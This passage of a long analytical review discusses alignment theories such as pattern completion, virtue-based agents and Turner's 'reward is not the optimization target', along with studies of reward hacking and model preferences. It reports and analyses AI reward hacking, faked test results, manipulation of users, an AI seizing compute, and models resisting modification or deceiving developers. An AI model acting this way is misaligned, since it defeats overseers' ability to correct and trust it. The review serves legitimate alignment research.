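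Many researchers, however, value reward-based theories because they help explain what dopamine does in the brain. The 2024 paper concedes that pattern completion doesn't immediately suggest a role for dopamine, but argues that the theory has its own links to psychology. A wrong choice can come from a weak network, which resembles a failure of knowledge, or from a faulty chain of reasoning, which resembles a failure of planning. That is a reasonable start, but a theory that explains brain signals as well as behaviour has an advantage that a count of assumptions doesn't capture.

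The 2026 paper reports that expert bow makers among the Hadza of Tanzania did not know about some of the trade-offs in bow design, and that most of those interviewed justified their choices with remarks such as "it is the Hadza way". This is evidence against the idea that each maker works out the best design, but optimisation could still describe the tradition as a whole, because generations of hunters may have kept the designs that worked and dropped the others.

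A fairer test of the theories would have both sides make predictions before an experiment. Imagine a canteen with two tray racks at the same distance, where nobody checks which one people use. A newcomer sees eight of ten colleagues use the left rack. Pattern completion predicts that she will probably go left, and that she would be less likely to if only five did. A theory that she cares only about effort predicts no tendency either way. The canteen could then offer people a small payment to use the right rack and see how large it must be to overcome the precedent. Afterwards, someone could rescue the reward-based theory by assuming she also likes to conform, or rescue pattern completion by rewording the description, so the experiment is informative only if neither side may do this.

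Even if pattern completion clearly proved the more useful theory, that wouldn't show that people never maximise. Leibo and colleagues say they aren't describing what people "really are". They follow the philosopher Richard Rorty in judging theories by their usefulness.

Their theory does suggest a way to build machines. A cleaning robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep stray phones, and AI safety researchers once worried that it would be hard to write a reward function covering every such case. The 2024 paper points out that a language model can already make these distinctions, so a designer can tell it to behave like a human cleaner. Such a model typically fails by drifting out of its assigned role. The argument was a good one in 2024, though developers have since made heavier use of reinforcement learning, which rewards results. A machine that completes cultural patterns also picks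 up the bad ones. The 2026 paper notes that a model trained only on text from 1950 would absorb very different norms about women and authority from one trained on text from 2025, and the theory provides no basis for judging either set better.

### Norms that go with a role

A designer therefore needs some way to choose which norms a machine should follow. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, propose that the choice should depend on the machine's social role. They offer this as an alternative to what they call the *preferentist* approach, a cluster of four claims:

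- People's behaviour is approximately the maximisation of how well their preferences are satisfied.
- Rational agents maximise expected utility, and designers should build and analyse AI systems accordingly.
- An AI system that serves one person should maximise the satisfaction of her preferences.
- An AI system that serves many people should maximise the satisfaction of their combined preferences.

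Optimisation is a description in the first claim and a standard in the second. The other two claims make that standard a goal for designers.

Tan and colleagues deny that rational agents must have complete preferences. They go further than Thornley, who asked only whether advanced AI systems will satisfy the axioms, not whether rationality requires them to. They add that for many utility functions, no feasible computation can produce choices that fully satisfy the axioms. Their deeper objection is that preferences come from values and reasons, and expected utility theory provides no way to judge which preferences are acceptable. A government can use the theory to work out how to trade equality against efficiency once someone has decided how much each matters, but the theory can't help with that decision.

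The fourth claim has a theorem behind it, which the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Suppose that an AI system and all the people it serves satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, that the people share the same beliefs about probabilities, and that the system prefers one option to another whenever all of them do. Then its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs:

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x).

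The theorem is sound, but if some people can't rank a career in music against one in medicine, they have no utility functions to add up. If they do have them, someone still has to justify how much weight each function gets.

A designer might try to avoid these problems by giving an assistant a different reward function for each task, but Tan and colleagues show that this can give the assistant a reason to manipulate its user. Suppose it earns 10 points for a day of proofreading and 4 for a day of debugging, and its user plans five days of each. It will earn 70 points if he keeps to his plan and 100 if it persuades him to ask only for proofreading, so an assistant that prefers a higher total has a reason to persuade him. They suggest giving it preferences only between results of the same sequence of tasks. It would then try to debug well when asked, but would gain nothing by changing what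 he asks for. However, it would also have no reason to avoid influencing him by accident, and they say it is unclear how to engineer such preferences at scale.

Tan and colleagues propose the ideal of a good assistant as the target for a general-purpose assistant. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows what a user wants. When a choice is hard, it helps the user understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It lets the user's values change without manipulating them, and it may refuse to help the user harm other people. Tan and colleagues argue that developers already do something like this without describing it that way. People who compare a language model's responses usually judge which is more helpful, truthful or harmless, and those judgements are better evidence of the standards for a good response than of what the judges want for themselves.

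This is a convincing account of what the judgements mean, but it doesn't remove optimisation from training. Developers still train the language model to score highly on a reward model. The reward model is still a proxy, now for good assistance instead of preferences, and Gao and colleagues' results give no reason to think that relabelling it would make its scores reliable. Tan and colleagues do accept reward functions for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade off their values. Their proposal mainly changes the standard by which people judge AI systems, and leaves open how to build systems that meet it.

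Someone also has to decide what the standards are, and Tan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate them. If most users would enjoy a model that writes out copyrighted stories, adding up preferences favours allowing it, whereas a negotiated standard might give copyright holders a veto. This seems fairer to the writers, but deciding who has a stake and who gets a veto is as contentious as choosing Harsanyi's weights. Negotiation does let different systems have different standards, so a society doesn't have to agree on one ranking of everything.

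### Promoting mathematics mathematically

Tan and colleagues leave the standards of a role to negotiation. In *After Orthogonality*, a 2026 essay in The Gradient, Peli Grietzer looks for standards in the activity itself. He claims that rational people don't have goals, and that rational AI systems shouldn't either. On his view, people act rationally by taking part in *practices* such as mathematics, art and friendship, each with its own standards for doing it well. A practice works when doing it well tends to lead to more of it being done well.

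Grietzer sums up his view in the phrase "promote x x-ingly". A mathematician promotes mathematics by doing good mathematics, and a kind person promotes kindness by being kind. His main example comes from the mathematician Terence Tao, who observed that the best mathematics, besides solving a problem or giving an elegant proof, belongs to a larger story, builds on earlier work and leads to further good work, often of quite different kinds. Tao took this as a hint that a single notion of good mathematics may lie behind the many separate measures of it.

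A consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, might treat the larger story as a means to more theorems. Similarly, if freedom reliably makes people healthier and more comfortable, a typical consequentialist suspects that it matters only for those effects, because counting it separately would count the same good twice. Grietzer instead takes such benefits as evidence that their source, here freedom, is worth caring about for itself. He notes that people who defend quantum physics often mention its applications without meaning that only these matter. People do seem to argue this way. But money also promotes health, comfort and the making of more money, and few people conclude that it is valuable in itself, so useful effects can't be sufficient evidence of that. Grietzer presents the features he finds in Tao's account as necessary conditions, not a full definition.

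The most precise part of the essay is the *material efficacy condition*. Mathematical excellence, for example, satisfies it if the most excellent mathematical actions are also roughly the ones that produce the most mathematical excellence in future. The condition only has to hold in ordinary circumstances. It would fail if a billionaire promised to give $100 billion to mathematics once a leading mathematician had done some long division by hand, because the long division would then do more for future mathematics than proving any theorem. Normally, though, a mathematician who wants the subject to flourish can do so by doing the best mathematics she can.

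Grietzer argues that this structure makes human flourishing a poor target for a consequentialist optimiser. One reason is that a practice restricts how its members may advance it. He cites the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright's argument that scientists who cared only about spreading the truth would predictably turn to fraud and propaganda whenever they were sure they were right. Science works better when they have to persuade one another with good research, since any of them may be wrong. Grietzer also argues that quantities such as "total philosophical excellence" lose their meaning outside the practice. A philosopher can ask whether her next paper will help the subject. An optimiser would also have to ask whether to fill the universe with copies of ancient Athens, and whether the second copy is worth as much as the first. Grietzer thinks such questions have only arbitrary answers.

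A consequentialist can accept the first reason, because it shows only that people get better results when they don't pursue them by every available means. The second is a more basic objection, because it denies that there is a total to maximise. It is persuasive about copies of Athens but less so about ordinary budgets. A foundation that can pay for either a telescope or a theatre has to compare astronomy with drama, and neither practice provides a way to do that.

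### Would an AI mathematician seize the world's computers?

An AI mathematician that promoted mathematics only by doing mathematics well would have no reason to bribe journals or threaten rivals. But it could do far more mathematics with more computing power, and Grietzer asks whether getting that power counts as doing mathematics. It isn't obvious where doing mathematics stops. A human mathematician picks up a pen, takes a bus to her office and perhaps buys amphetamines to help her work. An AI mathematician opens a programming tool, searches for papers and, in his example, "harvests Earth for compute".

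The material efficacy condition compares mathematical actions with one another, so it can't settle whether seizing computers is a mathematical action. Grietzer thinks that practices plausibly have natural boundaries but admits that the question is difficult.

His answer is that jobs such as finding resources belong to *support practices*, which have standards of their own. A good couples' therapist helps a relationship without becoming part of it, and someone who builds offices for mathematicians doesn't have to do mathematics. An AI that supplied a mathematician with computers would likewise have to act in a way that suited its supporting role. Grietzer recognises that this isn't enough either, because an AI therapist on Mars could treat its clients impeccably and still strip the Earth of computing power to serve them better.

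He therefore adds virtues that apply to every activity, such as acting carefully, kindly, respectfully and honestly. The AI mathematician refrains from seizing the Earth because it is considerate, and a considerate chess player or accountant would do the same. So the practice of mathematics doesn't itself rule out the seizure. It helps by narrowing what the machine tries to influence, but the most important protection comes from the virtues.

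### Does maximisation come back?

Grietzer treats a virtue as a practice without a subject of its own. He doesn't make it a goal because an AI that tried to maximise its transparency over its lifetime might deceive its developers today to stop them from making it less transparent tomorrow. A simple rule against lying is too weak, because a clever system can follow it and still mislead people. He wants a system that tries to become more transparent but won't use deception to do so.

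He gives a formula for this. An agent devoted to kindness rates each possible act by adding two numbers:

value = (score for how kind the act is) + (score for how kind it makes the agent's later acts).

Both scores have an upper limit, and the second limit is lower. Suppose that the first can reach 10 and the second only 3.

| Act | Kindness now | Later kindness | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort a grieving colleague this evening | 9 | 1 | 10 |
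| Telephone her briefly, then attend a course on bereavement | 8 | 2.5 | 10.5 |
| Blackmail a donor into funding a lifetime of charity work | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The agent chooses the course because it gives up a little kindness now for much more later. It refuses the blackmail, and would refuse however much kindness the money made possible, because the second score can't exceed 3. An agent that maximised its total kindness would agree to the blackmail if the money made enough later acts of kindness possible.

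The agent still picks the act with the highest value, so it maximises as a procedure. Grietzer describes this way of reasoning as seeking to optimise the total of action scores by means of high-scoring actions. In a footnote he also accepts that we may be able to describe it as maximising expected utility, with an unnatural-looking function. His opening claim that rational people don't have goals is therefore narrower than it sounds. They do aim at things, but they don't value the results separately from how they bring them about. They still differ from the agents that worry Russell and Carlsmith, because for them no future benefit is large enough to justify serious cruelty or deceit now.

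The limits don't protect against errors in the scores. Grietzer suggests that a language model could provide the first ratings of kindness. If the model overrates flattery, an agent that searches hard for the kindest-looking act will find flattery, and a low limit on the second score won't help, because the mistake is in the first. He proposes using the trained system to build a rating that human experts judge to be better, and then repeating the process. This is another way of correcting a proxy as its faults appear, so it works only if the experts notice them.

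### Can a virtue tell an agent what to do?

Some critics doubt that virtues can guide action. Consequentialism supplies a general method for turning intelligence into action, which is to predict what each option would lead to and choose the one with the best outcome. Virtues seem to supply no such method. To program a loyal friend, a programmer might have to specify what a loyal friend does in each situation, and the program would have no guidance for any situation left out. On this view, "loyal" describes the finished policy but doesn't help to produce it.

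The usual reply, which is correct, is that virtuous people think about consequences too. A loyal friend works out which kind of help would be useful, and Aristotle counted this practical wisdom among the virtues. But the agent still needs a way to choose based on its predictions. Grietzer's formula provides one that involves maximising a score. Under the theory of appropriateness, the agent can instead ask what a loyal friend would do here and complete the pattern, without searching for the best option. Human writing contains so many examples of loyalty and betrayal that a language model can often answer sensibly in situations nobody listed. The method is weakest where there are few examples to learn from. Nobody in 1940 could have built Wentworth's amplifier by asking what the builder of such a device normally does, although asking what a careful experimenter does might have helped.

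A virtue can also specify behaviour that is awkward to state as an outcome. For example, an agent whose objective is to minimise the gap between a room's temperature and its record of that temperature can write down 20 degrees and then heat the room to 20. Forecasters have the same opportunity when they can influence the events they predict. An honest recorder looks at the thermometer and writes down what it shows. This is easy to describe as a policy, but an objective with the same effect would have to specify which ways of making the record match the temperature are allowed.

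*Aligning to Virtues*, a post on an online forum, argues that integrity, honour, kindness and dutifulness would be better targets for AI systems than goals, fixed rules or obedience. It objects that goals give a system reasons to acquire power, rules are too rigid, and an obedient system will help a user harm others. In the comments, a critic asked whether anyone would want the Federal Aviation Administration, the US air safety regulator, to be run by an honest and fair AI that didn't think hard about consequences. Another commenter replied that a cold calculator told to prevent crashes would destroy all the planes. Both examples are caricatures, as the exchange itself made clear, because a virtuous regulator would want to know why planes crash and a sensible consequentialist would see some value in flying. But the exchange does show that "be honest and fair" isn't enough instruction for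 running an aviation regulator, which also takes knowledge of the job.

The same critic argued that an AI committed to playing fair would lose to one that was willing to do whatever it took. This concern matters for Grietzer's view because his material efficacy condition requires virtuous action to be competitive in ordinary circumstances. He compares two ways to become a great actor. One is to become President of the United States first and then use the fame to attract good directors. The other is to start in a regional theatre, do well and get invited to work with better people. The second works because acting well brings the skills and contacts that an actor needs. Similarly, the most effective engineering managers may be ruthless, but a kind manager can improve in many ways without becoming less kind. These cases are plausible, but Grietzer's condition for training is demanding. For every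 ability that developers need to reward, the system must be able to keep improving without limit and without becoming less virtuous. That may be possible for managing engineers but not for negotiating, where bluffing sometimes works.

### The problem of checking

*Aligning to Virtues* admits that virtues leave an AI system more discretion, which makes it harder to tell whether training has worked. A tester can check a rule against stating falsehoods by looking for false statements, but to check for honesty she has to decide whether an adviser who left out a painful fact was being tactful or evasive, and reasonable people will disagree. The post replies that AI systems will become harder to check anyway, so developers may as well plan for it, but this is a weak reason to add to the difficulty where a rule would work.

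The post also claims that people agree more about virtues than about other values. Several readers suspected this is because the words are vague. One asked what a dutiful system would have a duty to, and pointed out that people have killed for honour. People who all praise kindness may still disagree about whether a kind doctor would tell a dying patient the truth.

The post also suggests that a virtuous system would more easily keep its values if someone later tried to train it to do harm, so developers might even release it for others to modify. But a system that had learned a slightly wrong version of honesty might preserve that just as well. This makes checking more important, because the fault would be hard to detect, and also hard to remove unless the system had properly learned the virtue of accepting correction.

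Neither essay reports a training experiment. Grietzer sketches a training scheme in an appendix, and the post calls for empirical work on how different virtues affect what AI systems do. One reader cited Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 3 as a virtuous system that had resisted attempts to change it, but this is an anecdote about a model that wasn't built to test the idea. A small experiment could at least check Grietzer's formula. Researchers could train one system to maximise its total honesty over a long task and another to maximise the sum of his two limited scores, then offer both a chance to tell one lie that would make many honest answers possible later. Under the formula, the second system should refuse. The researchers would learn more by then testing that system in situations unlike those in training, to see whether it had learned to be honest or only to turn down that kind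 of offer.

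## Do systems produced by optimisation behave as optimisers?

Developers make most modern AI systems by optimisation, adjusting a neural network until it scores well on an objective. This describes what the training program does, but not what the finished network will pursue, if anything. The agent that ran to the coin's old position had scored well in training without learning to aim for coins. Similarly, natural selection favours organisms that leave many descendants, yet it produced people who use contraception.

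This matters for aspirations and virtues because developers would probably use some kind of score to train a system to have them. If such training always produced agents that pursued the score itself, the system would become a maximiser whatever its designers intended.

### Does a trained agent want reward?

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that reinforcement learning will not generally produce *reward optimisers*. He uses the term for agents that would reliably choose getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward. Suppose a person trains a robot to tidy up by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in the bin. In the simplest *policy gradient* methods, the training program then changes the network's numbers, θ, by

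change in θ = step size × reward × ∇ log(probability of the action taken).

The last factor is the direction that makes the action more likely in that situation. The reward determines how far to move in that direction, and the network doesn't need to receive it as an input. If the robot was recognising rubbish and reaching for it when the reward came, the update strengthens those habits. When the robot later works out what the button does, it has no habit of acting to get the button pressed. Pressing the button might change the robot so that it no longer tidies, so if it cares about tidiness, it has a reason to leave the button alone.

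One objection is that training selects agents that get a lot of reward, so it should favour those that want reward. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for anything that goes along with reward. If the robot is rewarded only for reaching a red bin, a robot that likes red things does as well as one that likes reward. Selection alone therefore doesn't show that training will produce an agent that wants reward, but it doesn't rule it out either. To rule it out, Turner relies partly on the argument that a robot learns about rubbish before it knows anything about reward, and so acquires other aims first.

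Some theorems guarantee that reinforcement learning finds the policy with the most reward, but they assume that the agent tries everything. A person who learned this way would have to travel across the world to take a sufficiently rewarding drug. Turner points out that a robot that tried every action would soon destroy itself, so he thinks we can learn little about real agents from the theorems.

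*When is reward ever the optimization target* reports an objection from the writer Gwern Branwen that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner has since limited his essay to policy gradient methods that learn without a model of the world. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, by contrast searches through future moves for those most likely to win, and its training also rewards winning. When programmers build a search for reward into an agent, reward is clearly its optimisation target. Turner's argument is about agents whose programmers did not do this.

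### What reward hacking shows

Language models often do well on tests in ways their developers did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported a time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol of anywhere from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time.

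In December 2025, Turner argued that such results do not refute his claim, because a model can find an unintended way to do a task without having reward as its goal. For example, it might write the expected answers into its program so that the program passes a test. Turner contrasts this with an experiment in which Anthropic gradually nudged a model towards rewriting its own reward function. By his count, the model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

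The low number matches Turner's prediction, but the model may also have left the function alone because its developers had trained it to behave well, or because it didn't detect the opportunity. Turner himself says that nobody knows how to reliably test why a model acted as it did. Even a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do this" may only mean that it is trying to do well.

He now thinks reward optimisers are more likely than he did in 2022. Language models are trained on text about reward before their reinforcement learning begins, so his argument about the order of learning no longer works. That text also includes many stories about AI systems that want reward, and a model may come to act like them. He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a reward optimiser spontaneously. He would count it as evidence against this prediction if someone published a system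 that, without being instructed or shown how to do so, tampers with its reward signal and chooses reward over the task more than 70 per cent of the time across varied situations.

A coding agent that fakes its test results does the same damage whether its goal is reward or only passing the tests, but its goal affects how developers should respond. Protecting the reward signal from interference would thwart an agent whose goal is reward, while an agent whose goal is only to pass the tests would keep gaming them until someone wrote better ones.

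### Caring about the grade

A designer could also deliberately make an agent care about evaluations. Some alignment proposals pair an *actor*, which suggests plans, with a *grader*, which scores them, and try to make the actor want the highest score. Turner's second argument is that this is a mistake, no matter how good the grader is.

He compares two children. One wants his mother to judge that he is working hard, and the other wants to work hard. Only the first has a reason to look for her mistakes, because he gains from any trick that fools her. When the second child's friends start talking about video games before school, he predicts that listening would make him daydream in class, so he walks away.

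Turner doesn't object to comparing plans. Someone who thinks of a few plans and chooses the one that feels best is using a grade, but isn't trying to find whatever would get the highest grade. The risk of choosing an overrated plan also grows with the number of plans graded. Suppose a grader badly overrates one plan in a million. An agent that grades ten plans drawn at random has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of meeting such a plan, while an agent that grades ten million will almost certainly meet one and choose it.

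Rohin Shah replied that if training has shaped the agent to propose plans that score well, overrated plans may be common among the ten. He also asked how the mother would end up with the second child rather than one whose values are almost right. A child who values challenging work might enrol in harder and harder courses while his marks get worse. A trainer who means to reward an agent for making diamonds might accidentally reward it for making pictures of diamonds, and the agent would then use all its intelligence to make pictures.

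Turner answered that an agent's values needn't be perfect, and that an agent with its own values tries to avoid mistakes about them, whereas one that wants a high grade looks for the grader's mistakes. But an agent that has learned to value pictures of diamonds instead of diamonds won't think it is making a mistake. Turner gives a good reason not to build an agent that gains by fooling its judge. His argument helps less with giving the agent the right values, because a trainer still has to judge its behaviour, and the trainer's errors can become part of what it values.

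### Do language models have consistent preferences?

If language models behave as optimisers, their choices should at least be consistent. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested this on 23 models, using 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes. They included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers repeatedly showed a model two outcomes, in both orders, and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), chosen so that the following formula fitted the answers as well as possible:

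chance of preferring x to y = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a point. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, for example, the model should choose x 84 per cent of the time.

The fit improved as models became larger. In the largest models, preferences formed a cycle, as the job candidate's did among his three contracts, in fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes. Random choices would produce cycles in 25 per cent of triples, because two of the eight ways to settle three comparisons are cycles. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes, even when they had to work out the odds themselves.

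The researchers ran two further tests for something closer to the pursuit of goals. In the first, they described 20 simple situations in which one starting point was more likely than another to lead to a good result. The larger the model, the more it valued starting points according to where they were likely to lead. This pattern disappeared when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities. In the second, models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility over 60 per cent of the time.

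This is good evidence that large models rank outcomes consistently, but weaker evidence that they pursue the outcomes they rank highly. A model that always picked the outcome most people would find more pleasant would have few preference cycles and would value good starting points, because people do. Choosing "A" also has no consequences for the model or the world.

The method also hides some inconsistency. A model that always answers "A" reverses its preference when the options are swapped, but it looks indifferent when the researchers combine the two orders. A model can't answer "neither", so the method also can't distinguish indifference from the kind of preference gap Thornley describes. This matters for the study's most disturbing results, such as the finding that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may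 deny this preference when asked directly. They take its choices to reveal its real values, but the choices could also reflect how the model handles an artificial question.

### Searching past good enough

Roland Pihlakas and his colleagues looked for maximising behaviour in language models by giving them long-running tasks that call for balance, such as keeping a quantity near a target. They reported that models sometimes did well at first but then started increasing one quantity without limit.

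In *SimulCost* (2026), a benchmark of physics simulations, language models choose settings for a simulation, such as how fine a grid to use, and each attempt uses more computation. Experts who read the models' reasoning found cases in which a model reached an acceptable result early but kept looking for the "optimal solution", although its instructions stated that every attempt counted. They also found cases in which a model stopped too soon and missed a more efficient solution. So these models were poor at judging when to stop, which is different from having a general drive to maximise.

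A lack of skill can look like a preference. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) studied language models that choose one experiment after another. The models tended to explore too little and stick too closely to options that already looked good. The study concludes that this comes from a gap in competence, though it resembles a preference for quick gains. The models overreacted to weak signals, and giving them an explicit estimate of their uncertainty only partly fixed the problem. Pihlakas's models may likewise have lost track of the target rather than preferring more, and it would take purpose-built experiments to tell which explanation is right.

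### Failures that serve no goal

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail because they consistently pursue the wrong thing or because they behave erratically. They gave the same model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. *Error-incoherence* is variance as a share of the total error. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time scores 0.

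In coding tasks, a program either passes a test, which counts as 1, or fails it, which counts as 0. If a model passes with probability p, its expected squared error is 1 − p. The bias² is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p), so

error-incoherence = p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p.

On a single test, a model that passes nine times in ten has an error-incoherence of 0.9, and this figure rises as the model improves, so a better model counts as more incoherent. With several tests, the measure also depends on how the failures are spread across them. If two models both pass half the tests on average, one that always passes the same half scores 0, while one that passes each test half the time scores 0.5.

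The clearest result was that models' errors were more incoherent on questions that took them longer to reason about. Those questions were also harder, so Hägele and colleagues compared long and short responses to the same question. The longer ones were markedly more incoherent but about as accurate. This is fairly good evidence that longer reasoning and incoherence are linked, though one critic suggested that the link might come from the questions rather than the models. If only one or two answers to a question have a short plausible argument, long arguments will reach more varied conclusions whoever is reasoning.

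As models in one family grew, their errors became more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that takes steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance. The researchers interpret this as networks learning the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it steadily.

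In a summary of their work, Hägele and colleagues wrote that as tasks get harder, failures are increasingly dominated by incoherence rather than systematic misalignment. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the measure can't support conclusions about dangerous AI. By that measure, a system with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost perfectly "incoherent" but hardly ever wrong, and a rock is perfectly coherent. The critic adds that in most of the experiments coherence stayed the same or rose as models grew, and that a small network's bias in the imitation task comes from a lack of ability rather than a different aim. One of the researchers agreed with some of the criticism, accepted that some of the writing had overstated the implications, and said "consistency of errors across samples" would be a more precise name for what they had measured.

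The researchers acknowledge a further limit. They believed that the objectives in their tasks had no serious flaws, and they worry that where an objective is flawed, the flaw will account for most of the remaining error as models become more capable. So their results don't show that a capable system trained on a bad proxy will fail erratically, since it may do exactly what the proxy rewards.

These findings are compatible with the evidence of consistent preferences, because a model can have a stable ranking and still act erratically in a long task. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over many answers to find the ranking, while Hägele and colleagues measured the variation around the average. Neither group applied Flint's test for an optimising system, which is whether it returns to its course when disturbed. Researchers could do so by undoing part of a model's work halfway through a task and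 checking whether the model restores it, then repeating this in situations unlike those in training.

### Would a non-optimising design last?

Even if a new system doesn't maximise anything, further training could change that. Suppose a system stops at a good-enough result in 90 per cent of its attempts and keeps searching in the other 10 per cent. Stopping brings a reward of 1, and continuing to search brings 1.2. If each round of training multiplies the frequency of each behaviour in proportion to its reward, the system will keep searching in more than half of its attempts after 13 rounds and in 91 per cent after 25. This can happen even if the system doesn't aim for reward, so Turner's first argument doesn't rule it out.

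Developers can keep a limit outside the part they train. For example, a separate program could make a quantilizer's random choice, and training the network would not change that program. But developers can still change the program themselves. A quantilizer can succeed more often when it chooses from a smaller top fraction of options, as in the crystal example, so a company whose rival has cut that fraction will be tempted to do the same.

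Hägele and colleagues argue that making a system behave as an optimiser takes considerable effort, because very few of the ways a system could behave would optimise a fixed objective. The critic replies that very few would produce grammatical English either, yet language models write it because developers trained them to. Companies are now putting considerable effort into building systems that work steadily on long, difficult problems.

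In 2016 Gwern Branwen argued more generally that economic pressure would turn *tool AIs* into agents. Tool AIs give information or advice and leave people to act, and some people had hoped that developers would build only these. Branwen argued that a person who has to approve every step is slow and expensive, so a firm that lets its system act will outcompete one that doesn't. He also argued that agents would become more intelligent, because a system that chooses which data to collect, which experiments to run and how to use its computing time will learn more than one that waits for people to make these choices.

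The economic half of the argument has held up well, as the spread of coding agents shows. The other half needs more care, because a system can choose what to learn without having broad goals in the world. A program that decides which part of an X-ray to examine more closely is choosing actions, but money or power wouldn't help it do that. Eric Drexler's 2019 proposal for *comprehensive AI services* extends this idea to many systems that each do a bounded task, including the tasks involved in improving AI, with no single agent pursuing long-term goals across all of them. The proposal shows that very capable AI need not be one agent with broad goals, but it doesn't show that companies will keep to such a design when customers want a system that runs a whole project.

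Competition may also favour less autonomy. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it completes a 50-step task only about 61 per cent of the time. A firm that has someone check the work at a few points may therefore do better than one that doesn't. This advantage shrinks as agents become more reliable or learn to correct their own mistakes, so it probably only delays the change Branwen predicted.

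Another reply is that agents will win but need not be maximisers. Turner thinks that an agent searching every possible plan for the highest score wastes effort and has to protect itself from plans that would fool its own judgement. An agent that considers a few sensible plans might therefore compete better. A critic of his second essay answered that if searching for high-scoring plans turns out to be useful, researchers will have to find a safe way to do it unless they can persuade everyone to stop. Branwen's argument gives developers a strong reason to let systems act, but a weaker reason to make them pursue a single quantity without limit.

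The strength of that second reason depends partly on who pays for the harm. In the training example, continuing to search was worth 1.2 and stopping was worth 1. If the extra searching causes an average of 0.3 in damage and other people bear it, the developer still gains by training the system to keep searching. If the developer has to pay for the damage, continuing to search is worth only 0.9, so the developer does better with a system that stops at good enough.
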